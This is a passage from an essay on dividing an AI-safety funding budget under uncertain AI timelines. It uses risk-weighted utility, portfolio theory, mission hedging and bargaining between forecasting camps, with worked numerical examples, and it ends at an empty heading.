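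One of her examples is a trip to the beach worth 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). Its expected value is 4. With r(p) = p², the trip is worth a guaranteed 2, plus 0.64 × 1 for the 80% chance of at least warm weather, plus 0.16 × 3 for the 40% chance of hot weather, or 3.12 in total.

The example fund has only two possible results, so its calculation is shorter. Spending everything on fast work has a 40% chance of achieving 200 units and otherwise achieves nothing, so it scores 0.16 × 200, or 32. Spending everything on slow work scores 0.36 × 100, or 36.

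| Fast/slow split | Good if AI arrives early | Good if AI arrives late | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 200 | 0 | 80 | 32 |
| 0/100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| 40/60 | 80 | 60 | 68 | 63 |
| 33/67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The best split is 33/67, which does the same good whenever AI arrives. Moving another million dollars to fast work would lower the fund's worst result by one unit and widen the gap between its results by three. Those three units count for only 0.48, so the fund would lose more than it gained. Moving a million the other way would lower the worst result by two units and create a gap that counts for only 1.08.

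A risk-neutral fund would spend everything on fast work and expect 13 more units. Buchak shows more generally that a risk-avoidant donor will split money between two equally promising charities unless they succeed in exactly the same circumstances. The donor will most want to split when one charity succeeds only if the other fails, as with fast and slow work. She adds that such a donor may still split when one charity is somewhat less promising.

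Maximin also gave 33/67, but Buchak's rule, unlike maximin, depends on the fund's credence in early arrival. With r(p) = p², the split stays at 33/67 while that credence is between about 18% and 58%. Above that range the fund would put everything into fast work, and below it everything into slow work. A risk-averse fund could therefore adopt Ord's one-in-five estimate instead of 40% without moving any money, while a risk-neutral fund would move all of it. At 40%, a less risk-averse fund with r(p) = p^1.1 would put everything into fast work.

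This is a reason to divide the budget, but not to give timeline camps their own money. The 33/67 split comes from a single calculation with one credence. Proportional buckets would split the budget 40/60, which puts too much into fast work. With square-root returns, the best split under r(p) = p² is 20/80, even further from 40/60.

### What difference-making risk aversion does to existential-risk work

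The calculation above counts only what the fund achieves and ignores how well the rest of the world is doing, so it reflects difference-making risk aversion. Laura Duffy applied that attitude to real causes in Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* She compared projects to reduce existential risk with malaria nets, road-safety laws, campaigns for cage-free hens and two ways of helping farmed shrimp. She divided the existential-risk projects into "conservative" and "risky" types. The risky type had a higher expected value but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy modelled each type twice, once with benefits lasting 100–1,000 years and once with benefits lasting 10,000–100,000 years.

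She used three models of difference-making risk aversion:

- *Difference-making REU* applies Buchak's formula to the change a grant causes. A project to reduce existential risk gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
- *Weighted linear utility* gives the same limited credit, but puts extra weight on bad results according to how bad they are, not where they rank.
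- *Expected difference made* gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, and puts extra weight on the most pessimistic estimates of how much a project lowers it.

For comparison, Duffy also applied Buchak's original formula to the state of the world as a whole, with and without ambiguity aversion. The table gives some of her scores. A score of 3 means $1,000 does at least 1,000 units of good, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the grant is worse than doing nothing. Units vary between models, so scores are best compared within a column.

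| Project | Risk-neutral | Difference-making REU, moderate | Weighted linear utility, moderate | Expected difference made, high aversion | World-outcome REU, moderate | World-outcome REU with high ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, long-lasting benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long-lasting benefits | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
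| Risky existential-risk project, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with long-lasting benefits goes from best to worst under all three difference-making models. This result doesn't require extreme caution. A risk-neutral person would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people instead of saving 10 for certain. Under difference-making REU, someone who insisted on at least a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 would reject every existential-risk project Duffy considered. The conservative projects do much better under expected difference made, where lowering a risk counts as an achievement even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

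Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and Rethink Priorities warns against reading the results as real cost-effectiveness estimates. The models also ignore diminishing returns and compare causes one at a time, so a funder can't use them to decide how to split a budget. But they show a danger in using this attitude to settle a timeline dispute. Both of the example fund's options are existential-risk work, so a fund very determined to make a difference might abandon both and buy malaria nets instead.

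This problem is hard to see in the example fund because its money always achieves something if AI arrives on the right date. Suppose instead that each unit is a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction, as in the earlier example of the two advisers. Spending everything on fast work then has an 80-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, compared with 67 in a million for the 33/67 split. Either way, the fund will almost certainly change nothing. If the fund can only save humanity or make no difference, even a very risk-averse fund should choose the higher probability and spend everything on fast work. It has a reason to split the money only if it counts reducing risk as an achievement in itself.

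### When the world's worst outcomes matter most

Outcome risk aversion can move money towards long shots that difference-making risk aversion rules out. Buchak compares three programmes in a world where a disaster would be worth −100, a triumph 100 and any ordinary outcome 0. One programme raises the value of the ordinary outcome to just over 1. "Existential insurance", such as work against nuclear war, cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as an attempt to settle Mars, raises the chance of the triumph by one percentage point. Each programme adds 1 to the expected value.

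If the disaster and the triumph each start with a 5% chance, then with r(p) = p² the insurance adds 1.9, the small sure gain adds 1.0 and the lottery ticket adds 0.1. A funder worried about the world's worst outcomes should therefore prefer the insurance, even though it will almost certainly prove unnecessary. An ambiguity-averse funder might not, because nobody knows how much such programmes change the odds.

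The example fund's choice depends on which arrival date is worse for the world. Suppose that, without the fund's help, the world would be worth 1,000 units if AI arrived early and 2,000 if it arrived late, and that the early world would remain worse whatever the fund did. With r(p) = p², the late world's advantage gets a weight of 36% instead of 60%, which leaves 64% for results in the early world. A million dollars of fast work is now worth 1.28 units (64% of 2), and a million of slow work is worth only 0.36. If late arrival were worse, perhaps because of decades of exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, fast work would be worth 0.32 units and slow work 0.84.

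| Attitude, with r(p) = p² where the fund is risk-averse | Fast/slow split, constant returns | Fast/slow split, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100/0 | 64/36 |
| Averse to making little difference | 33/67 | 20/80 |
| Averse to bad outcomes, early arrival much worse | 100/0 | 93/7 |
| Averse to bad outcomes, late arrival much worse | 0/100 | 13/87 |

If early arrival is more dangerous, outcome risk aversion also lowers the credence the fund needs before it backs fast work, from one-third to about 18%. Someone with Ord's timeline would then put everything into fast work. But Forethought expects the danger from other catastrophes to be greater the later AI arrives, so the fund can't assume that the earliest date is the worst in every respect.

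The size of the gap between the two worlds also matters. Buchak cites a result by Tarsney about donors who are uncertain how good the world will be regardless of what they give. If that uncertainty is large enough and its distribution has the right shape, even a risk-averse donor should choose the option with the higher expected value. So if the arrival date makes only a small difference compared with everything else the fund is uncertain about, the fund should split its budget almost as a risk-neutral funder would.

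Outcome risk aversion doesn't always favour preventing extinction, either. Survival makes terrible futures possible as well as wonderful ones, and Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that giving extra weight to the terrible ones can count against preventing extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers of the future directly. A timeline fund could do this by paying for work against AI-enabled tyranny as well as work to prevent extinction.

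### The case against minding one's own difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, which uses a fair coin, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails if the donor does nothing. Grant A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Grant B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20, say 22, on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 22.

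The world has an even chance of ending up at 10 or 20 with grant A, and at 10 or 22 with grant B, so anyone who cares about the world should choose B. But a donor who looks only at their own contribution compares a certain 10 from A with an even chance of 0 or 22 from B. With r(p) = p², B scores 5.5, less than A's 10, so the donor chooses A. This donor ignores that B helps most when the world most needs help. Fast work would also help most then if early arrival were the dangerous case.

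The problem gets worse with several donors. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Each dislikes the risk of saving nobody, so both take the safe option. Together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm.

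Something similar could easily happen to funders with different timelines. Take three copies of the example fund, and suppose that running both fast and slow programmes costs a fund $6 million in extra staff. If each fund protects its own record by splitting its remaining $94 million 33/67, together they achieve 188 units whenever AI arrives. If one fund does only fast work and the other two do only slow work, they achieve 200 units whenever AI arrives. But with r(p) = p², each fund scores about 63 by splitting its money and at most 36 by specialising, so all three split.

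The funds could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues accept that this would work within a group, but they wonder why the group should include only some donors. If it includes everyone, the donors would again care about the state of the world. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference oneself is always wrong, and suggest that it may come from a wish for a meaningful life. Although that motive is understandable in a person, it is a weak reason for a foundation to accept a worse result.

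A funder might reply that it can estimate its own effects much better than the state of the whole world. This is a reasonable excuse for ignoring the state of the world when that has nothing to do with whether a grant succeeds. The excuse is weaker for timelines, because the arrival date of advanced AI affects both the state of the world and whether the grant succeeds.

### Open Philanthropy's case for risk neutrality

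Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral. He knew this would seem strange to people used to investing, since few investors would accept an even chance of doubling their money or losing it all. Losing it all would bankrupt them, which has serious consequences of its own. Karnofsky saw no comparable penalty for a philanthropist who fails to do any good, so he was happy to take that risk for a large enough chance of doing a great deal.

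This is a good answer to difference-making risk aversion but not to outcome risk aversion, because humanity can suffer something like bankruptcy even if a foundation can't. A funder could agree with Karnofsky that its own failure is not especially disastrous and still give extra weight to the arrival date that would make the world's ruin most likely.

### What to settle before using a risk-averse rule

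A fund using Buchak's rule has to decide whose attitude to risk the function r should represent. Buchak lists the donor's attitude, that of the people the donor is trying to help, and some objectively correct one. According to Mogensen (2024), Buchak argues elsewhere that people should be highly risk-avoidant by default when choosing for others, especially for future people. But a fund can't survey future people, and as *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out, its choices may affect who those people are and how they feel about risk.

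The fund also has to apply the rule to its whole portfolio, not to each grant. With r(p) = p², a million dollars of fast work scores 0.32 alone and a million of slow work scores 0.36. Together they score 1.16, because one of them is sure to pay off. If the fund scored grants separately in two timeline buckets, it would miss this benefit and might turn down good projects in either bucket because they looked too risky.

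Finally, the fund must decide whether to count other funders' money as part of its portfolio. Suppose others spend $100 million on fast work and $40 million on slow work, as in the earlier example, but returns are constant. A risk-neutral fund would still add $100 million to fast work. A fund that wanted to avoid the risk of making little difference itself would add $33 million to fast work and $67 million to slow work. If it cared instead about the risk in everyone's combined spending, it would put all $100 million into slow work, because fast work already has more than its share of the total.

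## What financial portfolio theory does and does not show

A funder who splits money between fast and slow work is much like an investor who holds both shares and bonds. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose such a mix. Economists call his method *mean-variance* portfolio choice because it uses only a mix's average return and how widely its returns vary.

### How an investor reduces risk

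An asset's *expected return* is the expected value of its returns. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from that figure, and the square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*. *Correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely two assets move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in step). If an investor puts a share w of the money in the first asset and the rest in the second, then

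Expected return = w × μ₁ + (1 − w) × μ₂

Variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

where μ is each asset's expected return and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose shares in an airline and an oil producer each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%. A portfolio split equally between them also has an expected return of 8%, whatever the correlation between their returns. Its standard deviation is 20% if the correlation is 1 and about 14% if the correlation is 0. If expensive fuel hurts the airline exactly as much as it helps the oil producer, the correlation is −1 and the risk disappears.

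### The example fund as a portfolio

For the example fund, the return is the good that a million dollars does, and the variance shows how far the total could end up from what the fund expects. The correlation between fast and slow work is −1, because the arrival date alone decides which of them pays off. With constant returns, the fund's options look like this:

| Fast/slow split | Expected good | Variance | Standard deviation |
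|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | 60 | 2,400 | 49 |
| 33/67 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/60 | 68 | 96 | 10 |
| 67/33 | 73 | 2,400 | 49 |
| 100/0 | 80 | 9,600 | 98 |

By these measures, spending everything on slow work is a mistake, since the 67/33 split is no more variable and does 13 more units of good in expectation. Once spending on fast work exceeds $33 million, each extra unit of expected good adds about seven units of standard deviation. The theory doesn't determine whether that trade is worth making.

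Real programmes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the date. Suppose fast work has a 50% chance of failing even if AI arrives early but, when it works, does twice as much good as before. The correlation then weakens to about −0.6, and no split brings the standard deviation below 32.

If the whole budget goes to one fast project of this kind, the standard deviation is 160. Dividing the money among ten independent fast projects lowers it to 106, but adding more projects can't bring it below 98, because they all need AI to arrive early. Investors have the same problem with recessions, which hurt most companies at once.

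### Where the comparison fails

Investors accept lower returns for less risk because a loss usually hurts them more than an equal gain would help. As Karnofsky argued, philanthropists face no comparable penalty, so the example fund needs another reason to care about variance.

Using variance to measure risk also means counting good surprises as risk. Suppose the fund has committed to the 33/67 split and then learns that fast work does three units of good per million in the early case instead of two. It will now achieve 100 units if AI arrives early and still 67 if AI arrives late. This is good news, but the variance has risen from zero to 267. A fund that subtracted a tenth of the variance from its expected good would score the new situation at 53, down from 67. Under Buchak's rule, which is also risk-averse, the change would be an improvement.

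Spreading money over more grants can make at least one big success more likely without doing more good on average. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), the donation adviser Jack Lewars points out that someone who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of no big success. Dividing the same money among 25 such grants would cut that chance to 36%. But if a grant's results are proportional to its size, each success would be only a fifth as large, and the expected good would be the same.

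A commenter asked Lewars why donors shouldn't give everything to the option with the highest expected value. Lewars called this defensible but preferred to back several promising options. He also said that most major donors who took venture-style risks with their grants would quit after a year. If he is right, diversification may keep donors from quitting, and a fund can include that benefit in an expected-value calculation.

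Funders also have much less data than investors. An investor can estimate returns and correlations from decades of prices, and the price of a failing company usually falls quickly. Lewars notes that donors get no such signal unless they monitor their grants carefully. A small reduction in extinction risk has no market price. Transformative AI will also arrive at most once, so a fund can't use past arrivals to measure how well fast and slow work perform.

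Michael Dickens, who has studied how altruists should invest, says that few professional investors use Markowitz's method directly, even though they have market data, and that dividing money equally among asset classes works pretty well. Equal division is less helpful to the example fund because the amounts depend on how the fund labels its options. An equal split between fast and slow work gives fast work $50 million, but an equal split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk gives it $33 million.

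### The portfolio of all funders

An investor's retirement depends on that investor's own assets, but a vaccine protects people from a pandemic no matter which foundation paid for it. A funder who wants to make the world safer should therefore look at what all funders achieve together.

In the earlier case, other funders spend $100 million on fast work and $40 million on slow work, with constant returns. They will achieve 200 units if AI arrives early and 40 if it arrives late. If a small donor splits $1 million 33/67 between fast and slow work, her own results do not depend on the arrival date, but the gap between the two totals is still 160 units. If she gives everything to slow work, the gap narrows to 159. To reduce the overall risk, she should therefore give everything to slow work, even though this makes her own results riskier. If she is risk-neutral, she should give everything to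 fast work.

This usually holds even when returns diminish, because $1 million barely changes how much good the next dollar does. A funder large enough to use up the best opportunities in a field has more reason to divide its budget.

The small donor must also consider how other funders will respond. If she gives $1 million to slow work and a large foundation then moves $1 million from slow to fast work, she has in effect paid for fast work. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that a grant can draw new funders into a field or crowd others out, and that these effects are hard to model because nobody has good data on what other funders would have done without the grant. Small donors who all try to fill the same gap could also overfill it.

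### Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread money

A fund can check whether risk or diminishing returns is its reason for splitting money by imagining that every grant is certain to do its expected amount of good. Fast work would then start at a guaranteed 0.8 units per million and slow work at 0.6. With square-root returns, the best split would still be 64/36, even though there would be no risk to reduce.

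People easily confuse the two reasons for splitting the budget because the same move can serve both. With square-root returns and an uncertain date, spending everything on fast work has an expected value of 8 units and a standard deviation of 9.8. Moving to a 64/36 split between fast and slow work raises the expected value to 10 and halves the standard deviation, so even a fund that doesn't mind risk would do it. Going on to 20/80 removes the remaining variation but lowers the expected value to 8.9, so only a risk-averse fund would do that.

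### Rethink Priorities' Portfolio Builder

In 2024 Rethink Priorities released the Portfolio Builder, an online tool that accounts for both reasons. It divides a budget among global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For each cause, users choose how much good the money does at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how likely projects are to succeed, do nothing or backfire. They also choose a decision rule, such as expected value, either of the two difference-making rules that Duffy used, or a version of expected value that leaves out the most extreme outcomes. The tool then finds the split with the highest score under that rule.

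Maximising expected value often puts most or all of the money into existential risk. It did so in one example even though the inputs were pessimistic about the existential-risk projects' chances of success and optimistic about global health and animal welfare. With the same inputs and some risk aversion (a power of 1.54 in Buchak's formula, milder than the power of 2 used for the example fund), the whole budget went to those other two causes.

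The Portfolio Builder has no setting for AI timelines, so a user should put the uncertainty into the inputs by giving fast work a 40% chance of success and slow work a 60% chance. Another method is to run the tool once for early arrival and once for late arrival, then average the two recommended portfolios using a 40% credence in early arrival. For the example fund, with constant returns and no risk aversion, this would average an all-fast budget with an all-slow one and produce the 40/60 buckets, not the expected-value split.

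The tool would also mislead a risk-averse user, because it assumes that causes succeed or fail independently. On that assumption, fast and slow work have a 24% chance of both failing, but in the example fund exactly one of them always succeeds. The tool would therefore give the 33/67 split a standard deviation of 46 units when the true figure is zero, which would hide the main benefit of combining the two. It also assumes that there are no other funders.

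Rethink Priorities' newer model, which it uses to run its Cross-Cause Fund, does have an input for transformative AI. Each recipient fund gets a multiplier, which is below 1 if AI developments will probably make its work less cost-effective and above 1 if they will probably make it more cost-effective. The model separately accounts for the risk that extinction cuts a project's benefits short. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the estimates of AI's effects are the same for every worldview in the model. Rethink Priorities therefore treats those effects mostly as a factual matter, although its worldviews can differ on moral weights and risk.

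A risk-neutral funder needs only a single multiplier. If AI has a 60% chance of arriving late, slow work that does one unit of good in that case and nothing otherwise would get a multiplier of 0.6. To a risk-averse funder, a 60% chance of one unit differs from a certain 0.6. In its work on animals, Rethink Priorities separates the chance that a chicken can suffer from how much it suffers if it can. A risk-averse fund would similarly need to separate the chance of each AI arrival date from how much good the work would do if AI arrived then.

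### Investing an endowment to prepare for early arrival

A fund that hasn't spent all its money can also respond to timelines through its investments. *Mission hedging* means investing in assets that rise when the problem a donor works on gets worse. In the climate example from *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, a donor buys shares in oil companies. The shares do well if emissions are high, giving the donor more to spend on the climate, and earn less if emissions are low, when the donor needs less. For AI risk, the equivalent would be assets that rise when AI advances faster than expected.

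*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* describes the general aim as having more money when each dollar can do more good. If W is the fund's future wealth and C is the good each dollar will do, then

Expected good = E[W] × E[C] + Cov(W, C)

The covariance, Cov(W, C), is positive when wealth and cost-effectiveness tend to rise together.

Suppose the example fund waits until it knows whether AI will arrive early. A broad portfolio will be worth $100 million in either case. A portfolio of AI shares will be worth $160 million in the early case and $60 million in the late case, which also averages $100 million at a 40% credence in early arrival. With constant returns, the broad portfolio produces 140 expected units of good and the AI shares produce 164. The difference of 24 is the covariance between the AI portfolio's value and the good done per million dollars. The AI shares also make the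 fund's results more variable, at 320 or 60 units instead of 200 or 100, so a fund that wants steady results should do the opposite of this kind of hedging.

Dickens tested the idea in 2022 with more realistic assumptions. He asked whether an altruistic investor's next dollar should go into a hedge, such as shares in AI companies, or into the best ordinary portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money to increase returns. In his main model, a dollar becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress.

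He used three proxies to estimate how much AI progress varies from year to year. The revenues of American industries had a standard deviation of about 18–20%, performance on machine-learning benchmarks about 15%, and forecasts on Metaculus 4–9%. He also looked for investments that track AI progress. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of only 0.17 with benchmark performance, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He concluded that a simple hedge would have a correlation of 0.3 at best, and guessed that even a carefully designed one probably wouldn't exceed 0.5.

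The table shows when hedging beat a leveraged portfolio of shares and bonds from around the world.

| Standard deviation of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | At least 0.25 |
| 15% | At least 0.3 |
| 10% | At least 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Hedging lost to the ordinary portfolio in most of the cases Dickens tried, mainly because he expected the ordinary portfolio to return about 12% a year with borrowing, compared with 7% for the hedge. The hedge lost even under optimistic assumptions to a portfolio of shares selected for characteristics that have historically brought higher returns, which he expected to earn 19% with borrowing. It also lost under any plausible inputs in a second model, in which wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives. Dickens thought it 70% likely that AI-safety donors should not hedge with their next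 dollar.

If donors can't borrow, the ordinary portfolio loses most of its advantage, and Dickens thought such donors should probably hedge. Hedging would also look better if AI progress became much more volatile while donors still had time to sell their shares and spend the money. If advanced AI arrived very suddenly, their gains would come too late to use. If AI companies beat the stock market by just one percentage point a year, buying their shares could be better than holding the global portfolio, even with a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10%. But Dickens regards that as ordinary profit-seeking, and he warns that buying AI shares might speed up AI development.

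His calculations assumed that almost no altruistic money was hedging AI. Lewars now describes donors, including many AI company employees, who hold most of their wealth in a single AI company. If AI shares crash, much of the effective-giving movement could lose its funding at once, when a donation would be worth the most. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* adds that the shares might crash because advanced AI was going badly. A crash could also mean that AI was progressing slowly and fast work was less urgent. AI shares therefore hedge against early arrival but may not hedge well against disaster.

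Other funders' investments can reverse the case for hedging. Suppose they also own AI shares and will triple their spending on fast work if AI arrives early, but keep their spending on slow work unchanged if it arrives late. If returns are logarithmic and the example fund is small by comparison, a dollar of fast work will do only a third as much good as before. The fund would then achieve about 79 units in expectation with AI shares, compared with 87 with the broad portfolio. It should therefore find out what other donors own before it buys AI shares, even if it is sure that fast work has twice the leverage today.

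## Bargaining between timeline camps

The rules so far require someone at the fund to settle on a credence, or at least a range of credences, and then choose the budget. That may be impossible if several people control the money. Suppose Anna and Carla run the example fund together, and Anna puts the chance of early arrival at 75% while Carla puts it at 5%. They may never agree on how much weight each forecast deserves. They may also have different values, or each may control part of the money. In any of these cases, neither has to accept a pooled probability, so the budget depends on what they can negotiate.

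Some philosophers apply the same idea to a single person torn between moral theories. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes an approach that divides the person's resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, after which imaginary agents for the theories bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who would split her giving 60–40 between global health and the long-term future for similar reasons.

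### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem has a set of possible agreements and a *fallback*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version that gives each side a weight, so the best agreement maximises

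(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ is the value of the agreement by the first side's standards, d₁ is the value of the fallback, and p₁ is the side's weight. In their version the sides are moral theories and the weights are credences.

Now let the sides be two timeline camps, each certain of its own date, with weights of 0.4 for the early camp and 0.6 for the late camp. If the talks fail, the example fund spends nothing. With constant returns, F million dollars of fast work is worth 2F to the early camp, and the remaining slow work is worth 100 − F to the late camp. The product is

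(2F)^0.4 × (100 − F)^0.6

It is largest when F is 40, so bargaining gives the same 40/60 split as buckets sized by credence. The 2 has no effect because it multiplies every budget's score by the same amount. The split would still be 40/60 if fast work had ten times the leverage of slow work, or half the leverage. It would also be 40/60 if both kinds of work had square-root returns, for which expected-value integration gave 64/36.

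The fallback can change the result a lot. Suppose the fund has already signed contracts for $50 million of slow work and will leave the rest unspent if the talks fail. The late camp then gets $50 million of slow work even without an agreement, and the camps are bargaining only over the other $50 million. Fast work gets 40% of that, so it ends up with $20 million and slow work with $80 million. Real camps can usually work out their fallback from their contracts. For theories in one person's head, nobody can say what would happen if talks failed, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely compelling choice of fallback.

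The result also depends on the camps being certain about the arrival date. With the original fallback of no spending and the same weights, Anna and Carla would agree on about $33 million for fast work. If fast work had four times the leverage of slow work, they would agree on about $45 million, because each gives both dates some probability and so cares about leverage. If Anna bargained with Ben, who puts early arrival at 40%, they would agree to spend everything on fast work, because both put early arrival above the one-third threshold.

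### Ignoring the size of the stakes

The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures value, so it can be used when two sides have no common unit of good. In Karnofsky's example, averaging favoured chickens or humans depending on the unit, but a Nash bargain with equal weights would split a budget evenly between them in either unit. The solution also stops a camp from taking over the budget by claiming enormous stakes. If the fast-work camp claimed that its work had a million times the leverage of slow work, an expected-value calculation that accepted the figure would give it the whole budget, even at a very low credence in early arrival. In a Nash bargain with fixed weights, where each camp is certain of its own timeline, the claim wouldn't change the camp's share.

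But people who share values have a common unit, and the bargaining solution doesn't use that information. If Anna and Carla both accept that a dollar of fast work would do twice as much good, and both would accept 40% as the fund's credence, the bargain lowers the total they could expect from 80 units to 68.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, under the Nash solution, splitting the money 40/60 is exactly as good as holding a lottery in which the early camp has a 40% chance of spending all $100 million and the late camp has a 60% chance. The early camp expects 80 units either way, and the late camp expects 60. Yet most people who want to split a budget would probably prefer the split to a weighted coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging across moral theories, although they think bargaining's greater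 resistance to extreme claims might count in its favour.

### Deals between camps that own their shares

If the early camp already controls $40 million and the late camp $60 million, their fallback is to act alone, which yields 80 units for the early camp and 60 for the late one. Any deal has to improve on both figures. Rethink Priorities has sorted possible deals between worldviews into compromises, trades, loans, wagers, and cooperation between worldviews that share a cause.

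In a *compromise*, both camps fund a project that is neither's favourite. Suppose a project to secure laboratories against AI-designed viruses would do 1.4 units of good per million dollars if AI arrives early and 0.7 if it arrives late. Each camp thinks the project is 70% as good as its own favourite, but together they can put $100 million into it. The early camp then gets 140 units instead of 80, and the late camp gets 70 instead of 60. With constant returns, the early camp should pool its money if the project is more than 40% as good as its favourite. The late camp contributes more, so it needs the project to be more than 60% as good as its own favourite.

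Compromises can still be worse than an expected-value split. A project that did 0.9 units in the early case and 0.65 in the late case would satisfy both camps, but at a 40% credence in the early case it would achieve only 75 units in expectation, less than spending everything on fast work.

In a *trade*, each side gives up a project that the other finds harmful. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control who both donate to Oxfam instead of making opposing donations that would cancel out. Timeline camps could do the same if the late camp were funding AI tools that design vaccines and the early camp a campaign against those tools.

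Camps can also take turns paying for unusually good opportunities. Suppose the fund spends its money in two rounds of $50 million each. In the first round, someone proposes fast work that is three times as good as usual, and in the second, someone proposes slow work that is also three times as good as usual.

| | Early camp's result if AI arrives early | Late camp's result if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
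| Each round split 40/60 | 160 units | 120 units |
| First round all fast, second all slow | 300 units | 150 units |

Both camps do better by taking turns, and expected-value integration would choose the same budget. But if they bargained over each round separately, they would miss this deal, because the Nash solution would split each round 40/60.

The result of bargaining can depend on how many choices are bargained over at once, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as a serious problem. They imagine someone torn equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. If she treats these as separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let the two die and spend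 the money on reducing extinction risk. On either theory, that combination is nearly as good as the best one. There seems to be no principled way to decide how many choices to bargain over at once, but a fund can at least bargain over its whole budget before it considers individual grants.

The camps in the example knew about both opportunities in advance. Real camps would have to promise to take turns before they knew who would find the better opportunities. Open Philanthropy considered fairness agreements based on this idea.

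### Why a loan works better than a bet

A *wager* is an agreement to move money later, depending on what happens. Rethink Priorities thinks wagers may be among the most common bargains because the two sides don't need to like any of the same projects. Camps that disagree about when advanced AI will arrive seem ideally suited to wagers.

An ordinary bet would be useless to the early camp, though. If the camp won, it would receive the money after AI had arrived, too late for fast work. If AI had killed everyone, the camp couldn't collect at all. The two camps might also disagree about whether AI had arrived, since forecasters define transformative AI in many ways.

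The economist Bryan Caplan solved the problem of collecting the winnings by paying first. He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy the world (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. They agreed that the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, also adjusted for inflation, on the same date.

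Each bet works as a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Yudkowsky's costs about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Colbourn's, which lasts less than four years, costs at least 19%. A borrower who saw a 50% chance of doom by 2030 would expect to repay $250 on Colbourn's terms, the amount he received.

Colbourn had already made a deal like this for charity. In 2024 a donor who preferred animal welfare gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn promised €20,000 plus inflation in return, probably for an animal charity, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027.

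The example fund's camps could make a similar deal. Suppose the late camp lends the early camp $20 million now. If AI has not arrived by January 2032, the early camp will repay $30 million, adjusted for inflation, from its share of the fund's next budget, which is about 8% interest a year. The early camp can then do $60 million of fast work, worth 120 units instead of 80, and it doesn't expect to repay anything. The late camp does $40 million of slow work now and expects another $30 million in 2032. If the delay makes that later work 20% less valuable per dollar, the late camp gets 64 units instead of 60.

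Whether the late camp should agree depends on what would happen to the $30 million without the loan. If the early camp would spend it on preparing for a new predicted date, the repayment is a real gain for slow work. But if the fund would move the money to slow work in 2032 anyway, the late camp would be giving away $20 million. The loan would then only move $20 million from slow work to fast work, which would gain the fund four expected units if the credence is 40% and lose it almost one if it is 32%.

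The early camp may also be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, whether they expected AI to go well or badly. Since rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong. An early camp that believes the markets are wrong would do better to borrow from a bank at a low rate than to pay the late camp 8%. Colbourn couldn't, because banks required a stable income.

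### Making the borrower pay

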